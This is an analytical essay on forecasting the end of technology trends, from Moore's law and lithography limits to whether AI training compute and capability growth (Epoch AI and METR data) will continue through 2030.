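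The figure for the aperture depended on what chipmakers were used to. A larger aperture keeps the image sharp over a smaller depth, equal to 0.5 × wavelength / aperture². Chipmakers wanted that depth to be three times the smallest feature, which limited the aperture to 0.5/3, or 0.167. During the 1980s they learned to work with a depth equal to the feature, which allowed an aperture of 0.5, and lens makers found ways to build such lenses. Better light-sensitive coatings and process control also lowered k to 0.5 in the laboratory. Together these changes lowered the limit sixfold, to 0.24 microns, without changing the wavelength of light.

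According to Semiconductor Digest, engineers eventually used light to print lines and gaps about 45 nanometres wide, roughly a thirtieth of the 1977 limit. Feature sizes were halving about every six years, so a thirtyfold error in the limit shifts the trend's predicted end by about 30 years. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the same error in its limit would shift the predicted end by about two years.

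Cost predictions failed for a different reason. The cost of a new factory limited individual companies but not the industry as a whole. In the early 2000s, new chip factories became too expensive for companies with revenues of around $1 billion a year. *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (Gargini, 2023) recounts that many of these companies gave up manufacturing and had specialist firms make their chips. Those firms could spread the cost of a factory over many customers.

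The 2016 prediction was about half right. The spacing between transistor gates is 45 nanometres in the process that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC introduced in 2023, and 50 in Intel's latest. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* describes a plan from the Belgian research centre Imec in which the spacing reaches 42 nanometres in about 2030 and stays there for at least five years. Manufacturers would still fit more transistors into each area by stacking them. By the plan's figures, the area of a standard block of circuitry shrinks only 3.2-fold between 2026 and 2038, so density doubles about every seven years. The article concludes that Moore's law is still here, but a slowdown that large ends the trend by the definition used here. Manufacturers may make up for some of the slowdown by putting more silicon in each package.

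The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes the Intel engineer Mark Bohr as saying that the end of Moore's law is "always 10 years away". Moore's experience suggests why. He said in 1995 that he had never been able to see more than a couple of generations, or about six years, ahead in any detail. Engineers can name the obstacles beyond that point but don't yet know the solutions. Moore doubted that conventional optics would work well even at 0.18 microns, but admitted that some people had said the same about one micron.

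This record probably makes predictions of limits look less reliable than they are, because people enjoy retelling failed predictions about Moore's law. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, which was meant to replace optical lithography. Henderson points out that if the replacement had arrived on schedule, optical lithography would have seemed to have reached its natural limit, and nobody would have learned that it could go further.

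### Limits that held

In 1975, Moore correctly forecast that growth in the number of components per chip would slow. He split the yearly doubling into three factors: chips were getting 20% larger each year, finer features fitted 25% more components into a given area, and what he called "cleverness" added another 33% (1.20 × 1.25 × 1.33 ≈ 2). Cleverness mostly meant using space that earlier designs had wasted, and Intel's newest type of memory chip had no wasted space left.

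Without cleverness, the other two factors gave growth of 50% a year, and Moore predicted a doubling every two years. He expected the change to take about five years, because he knew Intel had larger chips of the same type on the way. Those chips turned out to be vulnerable to radiation from their own packaging and never went on sale, so growth slowed at once. Moore later said he should have trusted his calculation. He was also slightly too pessimistic, since Semiconductor Digest puts the new doubling time at about 18 months.

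Moore's limit was unusually secure because the used fraction of a chip cannot exceed 100%, and it was already close to that. The limits on lithography, by contrast, depended on lenses and coatings that people could still improve. Moore predicted a slower rate rather than a halt, because chip size and feature size still had room to improve.

In the industry's early days, Moore estimated that the insulating layer inside a transistor could never be thinner than 100 nanometres. He had assumed that atoms land on the surface at random and leave holes, but chemical forces arrange them into even layers, and by 1997 the insulator was about 3 nanometres thick. Carver Mead of Caltech calculated in 1971 that at 5 nanometres too much current would leak through. Lower voltages let manufacturers go somewhat thinner, but by the early 2000s leakage was a serious problem. Mead was right about the effect, but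 it stopped only one design, and the industry got past it with a new insulating material in 2007 and a new transistor shape in 2011.

Engineers also foresaw a limit from heat. In his 1997 talk, Moore calculated that two more generations of faster and larger chips would turn a 10-watt processor into a 400-watt one unless the voltage fell from 3.3 volts to about half a volt. The voltage did not fall far enough, and clock speeds stalled in 2004.

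### Combining a limit with the trend's age

A known limit is only one of the things that can end a trend. To allow for the rest, a forecaster can treat them as competing risks, meaning separate causes of which the first to strike ends the trend. If the causes are independent, the chance that the trend lasts s more years is

**S(s) = S_limit(s) × S_other(s)**,

where S_limit is the chance that the trend has not reached the limit by then, and S_other is the chance that nothing else has ended it.

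In 2023, for example, the trend in CMOS chip efficiency was about 20 years old, counting from the slowdown of the early 2000s. We can model the limit by assuming that the logarithm of the possible improvement follows a normal distribution with Ho and colleagues' central estimate and standard deviation. We can use Gott's rule for everything else.

| Years ahead | Limit not reached | No other end (Gott's rule) | Trend still running |
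|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 67% | 64% |
| 20 | 55% | 50% | 27% |
| 30 | 7% | 40% | 3% |

Over ten years, the limit adds little to the risk that the trend will end. The hazard from the limit rises as the trend approaches it, while the hazard under Gott's rule falls as the trend ages, so the limit becomes the larger danger after about 13 years. A forecast based on age alone would be nearly as good for 2033 as one that includes the limit, but far too optimistic for 2053.

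The table assumes that engineers cannot get around the CMOS limit, which the history of lithography gives good reason to doubt. If they have a one in three chance of getting around it without breaking the trend, the chance that the limit has not stopped the trend after 20 years rises from 55% to 70%, and the chance that the trend is still running rises from 27% to 35%.

The table also counts some risks twice. Gott's rule already covers every way a trend can end, including by reaching a limit, so multiplying it by a separate chance for the limit counts that risk again. The third column should reflect only the hazard from other causes. Of the four trends in the previous list that were running in 2000 and have since ended, two ended because of heat and voltage limits that engineers had foreseen. If foreseeable limits cause half of all endings, the remaining hazard is half of what Gott's rule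 implies, and the trend's lifetime follows a Pareto distribution with an alpha of one half. The third column then becomes 82% for ten years and 71% for twenty, and the trend's overall chances of continuing rise to 78% and 39%. Four endings are very little evidence for the figure of one half, but ignoring the overlap is certainly wrong.

Multiplying the probabilities also gives the wrong answer if the causes are linked. Suppose a trend has a 50% chance of avoiding a limit and a 50% chance of avoiding a loss of funding. If the two are independent, it has a 25% chance of lasting. But if investors leave only when engineers are about to reach the limit, both dangers arise in the same cases, and the chance is close to 50%.

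Showing that a limit is far away removes only one of the risks to a trend. If somebody proved that CMOS efficiency had no limit, the chance of the trend lasting another ten years would rise only from 78% to 82%. Checking several bottlenecks one at a time, as analysts do with power, chips, data and latency in AI training, can also understate the combined risk. If four independent limits each have a 90% chance of not stopping a trend, the chance that none of them stops it is only 66%. A list of limits also leaves out causes that nobody has thought of, as well as loss of interest, which is probably why the airspeed record stopped rising.

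## Will AI compute growth continue through 2030?

"AI compute" can mean several quantities, which have grown at different rates and for different lengths of time. The table applies Gott's rule to four of them, using Epoch AI's growth rates. The last column gives the chance that each trend lasts from December 2026 to the end of 2030, just over four years.

| Quantity | Growth a year | Start | Age in years | Chance of lasting |
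|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of notable AI models | 4.4-fold | 2010 | 16.9 | 81% |
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5-fold | 2020 | 6.9 | 63% |
| New AI chip capacity sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 2024 | 2.9 | 42% |
| Capacity of the largest AI data centre | 3.3-fold | August 2024 | 2.3 | 36% |

The data-centre trend is the newest and the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The growth rate comes from only ten data points. When Epoch AI varied these within their likely errors, the rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

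No site is likely to have much more compute than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Epoch AI then expects a return to trend, with Meta's Hyperion reaching 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. But that is below the fitted line, which would be at about 5.3 million by then, and growth from 1.5 to 3.7 million in 14 months is only 2.2-fold a year.

Epoch AI finds some signs that growth in new chip capacity has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

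### Which start date to use

Chip capacity has grown at its present rate only since 2024, after a surge in 2023. In *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, Emberson earlier estimated that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Counting from 2022 would raise the chance under Gott's rule that the trend lasts through 2030 from 42% to 55%, but the 3.3-fold rate averages the 2023 surge with the slower growth that followed.

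The right start date for the training compute trend depends on which models the forecast covers. In 2024, Epoch AI compared a single steady growth rate with curves that allowed the rate to change. For notable models of all sizes, allowing a change did not reliably improve the fit, so 2010 is a defensible start. For models that ranked among the ten largest when they came out, a slowdown around 2018 fitted much better, with growth of about 4.2-fold a year afterwards. Growth in training compute for the largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020.

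Epoch AI suggests that early experiments were small compared with the computers available, so researchers could scale them up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. Language models also started smaller than the largest models in other fields and grew unusually fast while they caught up.

Forecasts for 2030 are about the largest models, so the trend should be dated from 2018 or 2020. Gott's rule gives a 69% chance of the trend continuing through 2030 if it began at the start of 2018, and about 61% if it began in mid-2020. Comparable trends suggest somewhat higher figures. Technology trends that were running in 2000 implied an 80% chance of lasting four more years, and periods of very rapid national growth implied 73%.

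All these figures assume that the fivefold trend has continued, which outsiders cannot check. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on the leading closed models are limited after early 2025. In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, which xAI trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and released in July 2025.

It is not unusual for a training compute record to stand for 14 months. OpenAI's GPT-3 held the record for about that long after May 2020, as did Google's Gemini Ultra after December 2023. The record rose 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, based on Epoch AI's estimates. If it had risen fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest run by December 2026 would have used 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly ten times as much as Grok 4.

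Other evidence suggests that larger runs were at least possible. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power available to OpenAI rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is about fourfold growth a year, but the total covers everything OpenAI does, including serving its users, so it is weak evidence of the size of any one training run.

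### Earlier forecasts that growth would stop

Forecasters have misjudged the growth rate of AI compute before. In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, or growing 11.5-fold a year. OpenAI gave no end date but thought the trend could well continue in the short term.

According to Epoch AI's current figures, that trend had already ended. Training compute rose from 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP for AlexNet, an image classifier, in September 2012 to a record 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP for Google's translation system in September 2016. That is an 11-fold increase per year, close to OpenAI's rate. But by May 2018 the record had risen by only another third.

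OpenAI saw no slowdown because its chart ended with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, while Epoch AI now estimates about 1,400 times. If the record for training compute in May 2018 had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run in July 2025 would have used 750 times as much compute as Grok 4.

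Ryan Carey answered OpenAI the same year in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, published by AI Impacts. He calculated that the cost of record training runs was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, and that money would run out in 3.5 to 10 years, between about 2022 and 2028. In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser made a similar argument in *AI and Compute: How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive AI Progress?* They wrote that cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties made the 3.4-month doubling time unsustainable, and that AI could not rely on more compute alone for the next decade.

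Carey, Lohn and Musser were right that growth of 11.5-fold a year could not last, but it had ended years before the limits they calculated would have stopped it. According to Epoch AI, Lohn reported in 2023 that growth in the largest models had slowed after about 2017. The slower growth has lasted, with the compute record rising 250-fold between January 2022 and July 2025, or 4.8-fold a year. Anyone who read these warnings as a forecast that compute would soon level off would have been badly wrong.

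Simple extrapolation did better. Using only models released before GPT-3, Epoch AI finds growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest ones. Extending these rates from GPT-3 to July 2025 gives between 1.2 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4 falls within this range, but the top is 50 times the bottom.

### Four limits on a training run

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) is the most detailed analysis of what could stop the present trend. It projects that if training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the largest training run in 2030 will use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. It then estimates the largest training run that each of four limits would allow.

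| Limit | Available to one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first limit to bind, followed by chips. It estimated the power such a run would need in four steps:

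1. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts including cooling and other equipment.
2. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be about 5,000 times larger.
3. Chips would be four times as efficient by 2030, using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers would double efficiency again, and the run would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed for a given amount of compute 24-fold.
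4. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

On the supply side, Epoch AI expected the capacity of US data centres to grow from about 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of AI's share and could devote 80% of that to one training run, that run would have about 8 gigawatts.

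That is only slightly more than the 6 gigawatts needed, and the 80% is doubtful. Epoch AI later estimated that training, experiments and serving users each take about a third of AI power. If a company could use only a third of its power for its largest run, that run would have 3.3 gigawatts, enough for about 10^29 FLOP.

However, the total supply of AI compute has grown faster than the 2024 analysis assumed. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Together they would have at least a third of the 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI had expected for all AI in the United States in 2030.

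Chips also look less scarce than they did in 2024. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed one lab could get at most a fifth of the world's supply, so that supply would have to reach about 100 million. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million during 2027.

The data limit depends on how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. It is most efficient to increase both in proportion, so using 30 times as much data means training a model 30 times as large with 900 times as much compute. The largest known datasets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The indexed web has about 500 trillion, enough for a run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Text alone would fall short of the data needed for 2 × 10^29 FLOP,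 but images and video could roughly triple the data supply.

Developers can also have AI models write training data. This works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with computer code that can be tested. Epoch AI estimated that this might double the compute needed to train a model, and left such data out of its ranges because the evidence was mixed.

Latency, the time that signals and calculations take, limits training because the model must be updated on one batch of data before the next batch starts. If data centres across the United States shared a run, signals would take at least 110 milliseconds per update, which allows about 240 million updates in 300 days. With 60 million tokens in each batch, the model could learn from more than 10^16 tokens, enough for about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Delays between chips inside a data centre give a somewhat lower limit, still well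 above 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

This analysis examined what developers could do if they were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, predicted that developers probably would scale up, with training compute growing four- to fivefold a year. Its figure for the largest run of 2030, 10^29 FLOP, is half that of the earlier analysis. This figure also doesn't quite match the report's own forecast of a thousandfold increase, since it is only 200 times Grok 4's compute.

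Some of the evidence in the 2025 report was stronger than an extrapolation of the past trend. Companies were already planning and building the next generation of clusters, and their spending plans supported continued growth until at least 2028. After that, the forecast depends more on whether AI revenue, which had been growing two- to threefold a year, keeps rising fast enough to justify the spending.

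### Threefold growth would be enough

Reaching 2 × 10^29 FLOP does not require the fivefold trend to last until 2030. From Grok 4 in July 2025, the record would need to rise 400-fold in five and a half years, or threefold a year. At fivefold a year, it would reach that level in the spring of 2029.

If growth then continued at that rate, the largest run would pass 2 × 10^30 FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range for power, in autumn 2030 and reach 3.4 × 10^30 by the end of that year. So if the 2024 limits are roughly right, the fivefold trend will probably end before 2031, even if the forecast of 2 × 10^29 comes true.

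How much growth is still needed depends on the size of the largest run so far, which nobody outside the labs knows. The table gives three possibilities for December 2026. The middle one is a hypothetical undisclosed run.

| Largest run by December 2026 | Yearly growth needed for 10^29 | Yearly growth needed for 2 × 10^29 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (nothing larger than Grok 4) | 3.7-fold | 4.4-fold |
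| 2 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.6-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP (fivefold growth since Grok 4) | 2.1-fold | 2.5-fold |

In the first case, the trend has been flat for 17 months, and growth would have to recover almost to its old rate. In the last case, growth could halve immediately and the record would still reach 2 × 10^29 on time.

### Longer training runs

One source of growth has a calculable limit. Epoch AI found that the time developers spend training the largest language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. But long runs, as Edelman pointed out, leave a developer with outdated algorithms, and they leave it with outdated chips too. A simple model gives the best length for a run that must finish on a fixed date:

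1. A run that lasts T years has to use the chips and algorithms available T years before the release date.
2. If these improve at a rate g, what the run achieves is proportional to T × e^(−gT).
3. This is greatest when T = 1/g.
4. Algorithms improve about threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so g is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years.

This matches Epoch AI's central estimate of 8.6 months. If the trend continues, the largest training runs would reach that length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

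If training runs then stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall from fivefold a year to 3.6-fold (5/1.4). Epoch AI also estimates that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018. Without that third, growth would be 2.9-fold a year (5^(2/3)), close to what Sevilla and Edelman expected. Either way, the fivefold trend would end, but growth might still be fast enough to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

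This slowdown may already have begun. *AI in 2030* mentions reports that the largest training runs had settled at around two months. If so, developers could still get a one-time increase in compute of about four times by lengthening runs from two months to 8.6 months.

### A growing share of the world's chips

The compute used by the largest training runs has been growing faster than the supply of chips, which cannot go on indefinitely. *AI in 2030* estimated that a single large run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute while it was under way. If the compute per run grows fivefold a year, runs don't get longer, and installed compute grows 2.5-fold a year, that share would double every year, rising from 2.5% in 2025 to 20% in 2028, 40% in 2029 and 80% in 2030.

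No developer is likely to have 80% of the world's AI chips available for one run. The 2024 analysis assumed that a single lab might own 10% to 40% of them. By this calculation, the fivefold trend can continue only until about 2028 or 2029, unless chip production speeds up or developers get more computation out of each chip.

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* makes a similar argument about all the compute labs use, not only what they use for training. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and their compute grows a third faster than the total, their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% in five. After that, their compute can't grow faster than the industry's.

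The industry would struggle to speed up to match them. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the labs have used up the spare capacity, fourfold growth would require this spending to more than double every year. Doubling annually from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

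Compute could keep growing even if spending stayed flat, because companies would keep adding chips to those they already have, and each new generation would be better than the last.

### Lead times, grids and money

Epoch AI has also argued that investors will slow growth because large projects take so long to show results. Few of them would pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They are more likely to pay for one tenfold step, see what it earns and then decide on the next.

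Each step in expanding a lab's compute takes longer than the last. A lab can rent chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. Building a data centre takes one or two years, and building a chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the wait, on average.

OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and this had been growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would postpone this until about 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so one extra year per increase would explain only about two years of the delay. The other three years come from letting the delays accumulate.

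The article acknowledges that the size of the effect is uncertain. It suggests that each tenfold step might add only four months instead of eight, although its main estimate is a year. It also mentions ways to shorten the wait. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Investors might not need to wait for a finished product if tests of AI models become a better guide to what the models will earn.

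So far spending has sped up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple its 2025 spending. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but not against a later one, because neither company has yet reached the scale at which it would need new chip factories. The argument also concerns a lab's total compute, and Epoch AI allowed that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if labs devoted a larger share of their compute to them.

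Electricity grids are another source of delay. The 2024 analysis reported that new transmission lines in the United States take about ten years, and that new power plants had recently waited an average of five years for a connection. Developers can avoid some of this delay by generating power on site with gas and solar plants, which they can build in under two years. By 2030 the power supply would cost about 40% as much as the chips it runs, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to getting power, though permits and pipelines might be.

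Money may be a greater obstacle for the build-out as a whole. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 estimate that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings. They could do this for years if lenders expect AI to be profitable, but growth would depend on confidence, which can disappear quickly.

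### Wanting larger runs

Developers could also decide that larger training runs are not worth the cost, as probably happened with faster aircraft. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it was one of the largest models ever trained, and many people found it disappointing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

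That setback did not end the growth in training compute. Grok 4, released five months later, was trained with more than twice as much compute as GPT-4.5. Developers have also started using compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems and getting feedback on its answers. *AI in 2030* reports that models reason better when developers spend more on this training. But a lab can now improve its models in several ways, so it has less reason to put most of its chips into one enormous run.

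The trend could also end because growth speeds up. *AI in 2030* mentions a simplified economic model in which a large enough training run can automate all work. In that model, the best level of AI investment quickly rises to more than a tenth of world output. Automated AI research could also raise growth. Either would mean reaching 2 × 10^29 FLOP sooner.

Growth in the compute used for the largest training run seems more likely to slow to 2.5-fold a year, the growth rate of new chip capacity, than to speed up or stop. If the slowdown began in December 2026 and the largest run had by then used 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP, the record would still reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. If Grok 4 still held the record when the slowdown began, the 2030 record would be only 2 × 10^28 FLOP. This tenfold gap comes entirely from uncertainty about the size of today's largest run, so disclosing that size would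 improve the forecast more than agreeing on when the trend began.

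## Will AI capability trends continue?

Growth in compute matters mainly because it makes AI more capable, and capability has followed its own trends. In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used the Lindy effect to argue that these trends will probably last for years. His post, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, answers people who say that every exponential eventually flattens into a sigmoid, or S-curve. Alexander agrees, but nobody can tell from this when a trend will flatten, and forecasters of solar power and birth rates repeatedly expected the flattening too early.

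Alexander thinks the best forecasts come from understanding what drives a trend. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can predict when an epidemic will slow. AI forecasters understand data centres fairly well, but they don't know how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, or whether larger models will keep getting better. For anyone who doesn't understand the field at all, Alexander recommends defaulting to "Lindy's Law", the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. He dates the present era of AI from 2019, so it has lasted seven years and should last about seven more. Assuming a Pareto distribution, he puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

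That figure comes from Gott's rule. A seven-year-old trend has a 7/9 chance of reaching nine years, so the chance that it ends first is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. Under this rule, lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution with an alpha of 1, which has an infinite mean, so "on average" must mean the median. Alexander does write "median" when he explains the rule with a geyser. If the mean remaining life were equal to the age, alpha would be 2, and the chance of ending within two years would be 1 − (7/9)², or 40%.

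Alexander then argues that anyone who claims AI will never reach some alarming level should either present a model of what will stop it or explain why they don't default to Lindy's Law.

### When the trend began

Alexander's own rule is to measure a mysterious trend's age from the last time it changed shape. By that rule, seven years is too long for the trend in AI progress, because its pace changed in 2024.

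Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for this change on four measures: Epoch's capabilities index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and a programming test called WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly six months ahead. On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines (on a logarithmic scale for time horizons), one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. WeirdML showed no change of pace, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

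The speed-up may be narrower than it looks, because all three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. Computers can check the answers in those fields, so developers can train models on such problems directly. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, and if the trend follows one of them, it has no definite age.

An online analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates that the time horizon is growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The table applies Gott's rule as of December 2026 to four possible starting dates. The last date comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which estimated that the company's models began to improve faster in October 2025.

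| Start of the present trend | Age in years | Chance of ending within two years | Chance of lasting through 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, Alexander's date | 7.9 | 20% | 66% |
| 2024, faster growth in time horizons | 2.9 | 41% | 42% |
| September 2024, first reasoning models | 2.2 | 47% | 35% |
| October 2025, faster progress at Anthropic | 1.2 | 63% | 22% |

Alexander's conclusion is better supported than his 22% estimate. He was arguing with people who expect a slowdown, but under Gott's rule a speed-up also ends a trend, as one did in 2024. If half of all endings are speed-ups, a trend that began in September 2024 has about a 24% chance of slowing down within two years, which happens to be close to his estimate.

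A slowdown might also only delay the point at which AI reaches the alarming level. Suppose that level is a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and the horizon now is 16 hours. AI would reach it in one year at tenfold annual growth and in about two years at the old threefold rate. To argue that AI will never reach it, someone would have to show that there is a ceiling below that level, and the end of a trend isn't enough to show that.

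### Who notices the trend, and what they know

Alexander's geyser example, like Monton and Kierland's, assumes that the visitor arrives at a random time, but people don't come across AI trends at random times. The oldest model on METR's time-horizon chart was released in 2019, but METR first published the chart in March 2025, when the line was already long enough to be striking. If nobody could have asked Alexander's question before then, Gott's reasoning would cover only the 14 months from the chart's publication to Alexander's post, and the chance of the trend ending within two years would be 63%. March 2025 is surely too late a starting point, since people were extrapolating AI progress well before that, but 2019 is probably too early. Growing public attention adds to the problem by making late observers more common than early ones.

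Because the geyser analogy fails, it can't justify Alexander's 22%. The number could still be right, since under Caves's correction only the prior matters once the age is known. Alexander could reach almost the same number from Ord's argument about an unknown hazard.

Few people know so little about AI that they need the rule. A person who has seen METR's chart probably also knows that AI companies are spending heavily on chips and that this spending can't keep multiplying indefinitely. The technology trends that were running in 2000 ended at a rate that implies an 11% chance of ending within two years, half of Alexander's figure. Spells of very rapid national growth imply 14%. But the fivefold growth in training compute seems likely to slow by about 2029, which could also slow progress in capability. Each of these facts is better evidence than the trend's age, though together they don't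 give a precise forecast.

Alexander would accept much of this, because he offers Lindy's Law only as a fallback. He is arguing mainly against sceptics who have no model but still feel sure of a plateau. The argument works against them, but it works equally well against people without a model who feel sure that progress will continue at its present pace, because the rule gives a trend that began with reasoning models only a 35% chance of lasting through 2030.

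One commenter on a follow-up post at Astral Codex Ten thought the burden was on sceptics to explain why AI's progress would stop, after it had gone from simple chatbots to web search, then to step-by-step reasoning, and then to agents that carry out whole tasks. Another wanted believers to compare their forecasts with the many failed predictions about earlier technologies, and to give a structural argument for why the same blind spots don't affect AI.

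A third reader was persuaded by Alexander's causal point that AI companies concentrate on scaling because it still works, and that if it stopped working they could all start looking for new methods at once. This is a better argument than Lindy's Law because it identifies what could keep the broad trend going after one technique stalls. But it doesn't show that a new method would arrive in time. Aircraft makers also had engineers and money in the 1970s, but the airspeed record from that decade still stands.

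### A plateau forecast in February 2026

Alexander's prime example of a sigmoid called too early is a paper from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They fitted the curve

h = γ × e^x / (1 + e^x), with x = δ₁d + δ₂,

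where h is the time horizon, d is the model's release date, and γ, δ₁ and δ₂ are constants estimated from the data. The curve rises almost exponentially at first and levels off at γ. Its inflection point, where growth in hours per year is fastest, came out at 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote.

A curve of this kind reaches half its final height at its inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after the inflection point, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and the curve's typical error was about five minutes. So the fit implies a plateau of no more than about four and a half hours.

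METR's results had already passed that level. According to the update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation added Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, with an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. It added GPT-5.2, at about six and a half hours, on 4 February 2026, five days before the date on the paper. Claude Opus 4.6 followed on 20 February, at about 12 hours. The estimates are very uncertain (the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over twenty), but three in a row above the supposed ceiling are hard to attribute to chance.

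The fit went wrong largely because Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error in the horizon itself, while METR works with its logarithm. A 10% miss on GPT-5 is about 14 minutes, or 188 when squared. Giving GPT-4 a horizon of zero instead of its actual four minutes adds only 16. The curve therefore depended almost entirely on the last few models, and the five years of growth before them barely affected it. METR had warned about a related problem, that small differences in the early data can make such curves plateau at wildly different levels.

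The paper's second model is more interesting. It splits a model's horizon into two parts:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

"Base" is what a model can do without extended reasoning, and "reasoning" is the boost from training it to work through problems step by step. Each follows its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several such curves, each starting later than the one before, grows roughly exponentially until the last curve passes its inflection point, and then levels off. On METR's data, the base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was expected to reach its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

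This is the same pattern as jets taking over from piston engines, and a sensible way to think about AI progress. But the plateau comes from the model's assumptions. The model has two S-curves because there had been two technologies, and it doesn't allow for a third. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave it to others to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely. They say they were offering a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast. A version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

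Their modest claim has some support. Another analysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable curves to METR's newer data. All four fit the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

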